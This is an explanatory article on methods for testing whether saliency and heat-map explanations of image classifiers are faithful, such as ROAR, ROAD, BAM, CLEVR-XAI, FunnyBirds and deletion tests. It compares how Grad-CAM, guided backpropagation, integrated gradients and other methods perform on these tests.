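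*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small CIFAR-10 images and also found that guided backpropagation performed poorly. Networks retrained without the pixels that guided backpropagation marked as important lost no accuracy until 70% of each image had been removed.

A ROAR curve can be flat even when the marked pixels were important to the original network. Suppose a headboard and a duvet are each enough to identify a bedroom. The original network may use the headboard, but a network retrained on images without it can learn to use the duvet. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that testing several levels of removal should reveal it, because accuracy will drop sharply once every copy of the information has been removed.

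Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. It ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would have with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

### Better filling-in and the problem of blur

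Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it can teach the network to recognise the holes, such as the bed-shaped grey hole left by removing a whole bed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the holes harder to see by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. ROAD skips retraining because, with this filling-in, the rankings of methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when removing the most important pixels first, and 0.94 when removing the least important first.

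Neither test solves a problem with the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two choices of pixels that contain no information about any network. One removes random single pixels and the other a random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on bird photographs, where a lower value counts as a better map:

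| Share of the image removed | Random pixels, accuracy (%) | Random rectangle, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a bird with every second pixel missing is still easy to recognise, but a rectangle can hide the entire head. Maps that mark compact areas therefore have an advantage in tests that remove the marked pixels, whether or not the network uses those areas.

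Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from various methods, along with a few control maps, before running the tests. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and in 78 of 81 using ROAD. The blur uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, according to a result from information theory called the data processing inequality.

A map can get a better score while losing all its information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. One map marks the first pixel for half of the networks and the second pixel for the other half. Another map marks the first pixel for every network. Once the marked pixel is set to black, the best possible accuracy is 75% with the first map and 50% with the second, so ROAR gives the second map the better score.

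The blur experiment is weaker evidence against ROAR than it may seem. A gradient map is very noisy, so averaging neighbouring pixels can make its ranking more accurate even though the total information falls. Noise reduction can't explain the random rectangle result, which shows that comparing a fine gradient map with a smooth Grad-CAM map requires a control with randomly placed patches of the same size.

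### Objects pasted into scenes

For most photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network will use. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made images in which the relative importance of one object is clear. Their dataset, BAM, combines ten kinds of object from COCO, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene's size and pasted it at a random position. Each of the 100 pairings of object and scene has 1,000 images.

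Each image has an object label and a scene label. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, using the same images. They then checked that the two networks relied on different parts:

| Test images | Object network, accuracy (%) | Scene network, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |
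| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The object network relies on the object and does not use the scene, while the scene network is slightly more accurate when the object is removed. A correct map should therefore be bright over the dog for the object network and much darker over the same dog for the scene network.

The model contrast score is the difference between these two brightness values. To measure each brightness, Yang and Kim rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, average it over the object's pixels, and then average the results over the correctly classified images. If the brightness is 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the score is 0.4. A method that outlines the dog regardless of what the network has learned might give 0.6 for both networks, so its score would be zero.

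Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency maps. Guided backpropagation gave similar values for both networks. TCAV did slightly better than Grad-CAM, but it measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" and does not produce a map.

In a finer version of the test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks and varied how many scene classes contained a dog. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the dog was a useful clue, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The Grad-CAM maps grew dimmer over the dog as it became less useful, but the guided backpropagation images always showed its edges.

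Two further measures test for false positives within a single network. The input dependence rate compares the map over a pasted object with the map over the same patch of scene before pasting. For the scene network, the map should be darker over the object than over the patch it replaced. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient map met this condition most often, while a randomly chosen region meets it about half the time.

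To measure the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed any of the class scores. In one example, the change had a total size of 0.2, while the scores themselves had a total size of 31.9. A good map should then change by less than 10% over the dog. Most methods failed in more than 80% of images, and only Grad-CAM and the gradient map did better. Integrated gradients and other methods that multiply by the pixel values are especially prone to this failure, because the dog is clearly visible even when it has no effect on the scores.

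Of these tests, BAM suits scene networks best because it directly tests whether a method marks an object that the network has learned to ignore. But it tests only for false alarms. BAM's objects are unrelated to their scenes by design, whereas a real bed is evidence for "bedroom", so a good result does not show that a method would find the bed when it matters. The input dependence rate also assumes that the covered patch of scene was important in each image, which is true only on average.

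The conditions also suit Grad-CAM. The objects are large, so the coarse cells of its map matter little, and averaging the gradients does no harm at the end of a ResNet-50.

### Questions about coloured shapes

Grad-CAM did far worse on CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues' collection of 10,000 computer-drawn images. Each image shows three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey floor, and a network receives it with a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". Only the sphere is relevant, so a correct map should be bright there and dark over the other shapes. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly.

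| Method | Share on the object in question | Same, large objects only | Share on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

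On average, 71% of the brightness in a deconvolution image lay on the empty background. This is strong evidence against the method, because the background contains almost nothing that could help to answer the questions. The network might use the shapes' shadows there to recognise a cylinder, but not to identify its colour. Even for questions about colour, only 24% of the brightness lay on the right object.

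Every method scored higher on large objects. Guided backpropagation scored higher than the gradient map overall, but lower on large objects.

Guided backpropagation did surprisingly well for a method that failed the randomisation test and hardly distinguished between BAM's two networks. About four fifths of the brightness it placed on shapes lay on the right one (0.58 of 0.72). A map that ignored the question could not do this when an image can contain up to ten shapes. Arras and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test is too far removed from the task of explaining a real prediction.

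Another possible explanation is the network's design. The question enters only after the convolutional layers, and the later layers compare pairs of positions to find the right object. In the backward pass, most of the signal may so reach the convolutional layers at the correct position, where guided backpropagation redraws whatever is there. Applying its rule in the later layers as well improved the result by about 0.10. An image classifier does not have to select one of several objects, so the success may not carry over to bedrooms.

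Grad-CAM fails for a related reason. It gives each feature map a single weight, so it cannot isolate the cube that a question is about when another cube activates the same maps. Its coarse grid cells also extend past the edges of small shapes.

All the CLEVR-XAI scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when it started from an average grey image but only 0.27 from the usual black one. Deconvolution would have scored close to zero if they had applied its rule to the whole network instead of only the convolutional layers. Ordinary photographs don't come with masks to guide such choices.

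### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses images of 50 imaginary species of bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so an image of a bird without a beak is not unusual to the network. The fall in the class score when the beak is removed is therefore a fair measure of the beak's importance.

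To score a map, Hesse and colleagues add up its brightness within each part and compare the order of the parts with their true order of importance. The measure is

$$\text{correctness}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\bar\rho}{2}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the rank correlation averaged over the images. If the true order is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes and the map gives wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet, the correlation is 0.8 and the score is 0.9. A random order scores 0.5 on average. Other measures test whether a map finds enough parts to support the answer, includes irrelevant ones, or changes when the class changes.

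Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, but did not include deconvolution or guided backpropagation. The maps were weakest on correctness. They were better at finding the important parts than at showing how much each one mattered. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any of the networks. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss small parts. The ranking of methods changed from one network to another, so a result for VGG-16 may not hold for ResNet-50.

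Removing one part at a time can underestimate the importance of parts that can substitute for each other, as with the objects deleted from bedrooms. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a real network may not treat the parts separately. If either the beak or the tail were enough to identify a species, a map that correctly marked both would lose points.

### Grids of several photographs

Another test combines photographs of different classes into one image, for example a cat, a bus, a piano and a mushroom in a 2 by 2 grid. The brightness in a map for "bus" should fall in the bus's quarter. The score is the share of brightness that falls in the correct quarter, averaged over the four classes.

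This removes the advantages of large and central objects, because every photograph has the same area. It also directly tests whether a map depends on the class. If a method produces the same map for all four classes, its four shares add up to 1, so the average is exactly 0.25, however sharp the map looks. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation images hardly change with the class in ordinary classifiers, so they should score close to 0.25.

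Hesse and colleagues point out that a grid is unlike the images the network trained on. The network may also legitimately use other quarters of the grid. If the piano counts against "bus", a map that includes negative evidence should mark the piano too.

### Whether maps help people

Heat maps are meant to help people understand a network. Yang and Kim describe two kinds of user study. In one, people use the maps to carry out a task. In the other, they see explanations and then try to predict what the network will do.

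Asking people which map looks better does not test whether a map is right, as the comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM showed. Hesse and colleagues point out that people cannot directly judge whether a map is correct for a complex network, and that user studies are expensive and subject to human biases.

Asking people to predict the network's output is a better test if the photographs include some of its mistakes. When the network correctly labels a bedroom, anyone who recognises the bed can guess its answer without a map. People have learned something from the map only if they also get better at predicting errors, such as the network missing a computer mouse that has no keyboard beside it. A control group should see maps from other photographs, since any coloured overlay might make people look more carefully.

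Some of this checking can be done without people. The network ProtoPNet explains its answers by showing patches of training images that it treats as similar. Hesse and colleagues found that only 510 of 1,000 such patches shared a part of the bird with their supposed match, and that 26.3% touched no part of the bird. An earlier study with human participants had reached much the same conclusion about the network.

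Maps might also help people correct a network. The network in *SL-CBM* scores concepts such as horns, produces a map for each concept, and calculates the class from the scores alone. Someone who sees that the "horn" map highlights the tail of an aeroplane could set that score to zero and check whether the answer improves. However, the paper notes that in most experiments of this kind, a program makes the corrections automatically. These experiments show that correct concept scores improve the answer, but they don't test whether people can find the wrong scores by looking at maps.

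### When the tests disagree

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter and colleagues, October 2026) applied several of these tests to its two brain-scan networks, one of which had extra training for consistent Grad-CAM maps. The table gives averages over five divisions of the patients, with the variation between the divisions after each figure:

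| Test | Ordinary training | With extra training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 ± 3.76 | 36.02 ± 4.00 | Extra training |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | Extra training |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 | Ordinary training |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | Neither |

The results support the conclusion in the paper's title. The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them is 0.37 for both networks. This would happen if the retrained network simply gave higher probabilities to damaged scans, with no change in the quality of its maps, which may explain why the two scores disagree.

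The average also does not show that the extra training had opposite effects on the two scores for meningiomas. Insertion got worse, from 0.96 to 0.90, and deletion got better, from 0.69 to 0.41. The changes in the overall insertion and deletion scores are smaller than the variation between groups of patients, so they are weak evidence that the training helped or hurt. The improvement in the pointing game is about twice that variation.

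In September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* showed how much a deletion score can depend on what replaces the missing pixels. It tested seven kinds of map on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Here are the results for three of them and for a random order, with lower scores being better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Patch left out of the calculation |
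|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM appears slightly worse than a random order when patches are replaced with black, but is clearly better than random when the transformer leaves them out. The black used here was darker than anything in the test scans, so blacking out almost any patch disrupted the network, and the differences between the maps nearly disappeared.

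The best two methods tied over the full curve, but gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of removals, scoring 0.110 compared with 0.117 for the other method. These early removals matter most to someone who looks only at the brightest part of a map.

Another choice is whether to compare maps for one class with maps that cover all classes. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over the classes worsened their deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage in this test therefore came from information about the class. The classifier was right for only 57% of the scans, so the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate classifier.

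Researchers now run several tests on a map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends combining either deletion and insertion or ROAR with a check against regions that experts have marked. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested their maps by removing pixels, evaluating them on FunnyBirds, comparing them with outlined objects and using human judges.

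Leaving patches out is easy for a transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches, but a convolutional network needs a value at every position. Elisha and colleagues partly solve this problem when they calculate how a convolutional network represents part of an object, such as a beak. They carry the mask through the network and keep only the activations that come from visible pixels, with a little padding at the edge in the first layer. Their purpose was to represent concepts, but the same technique might allow a fairer deletion test for scene networks.
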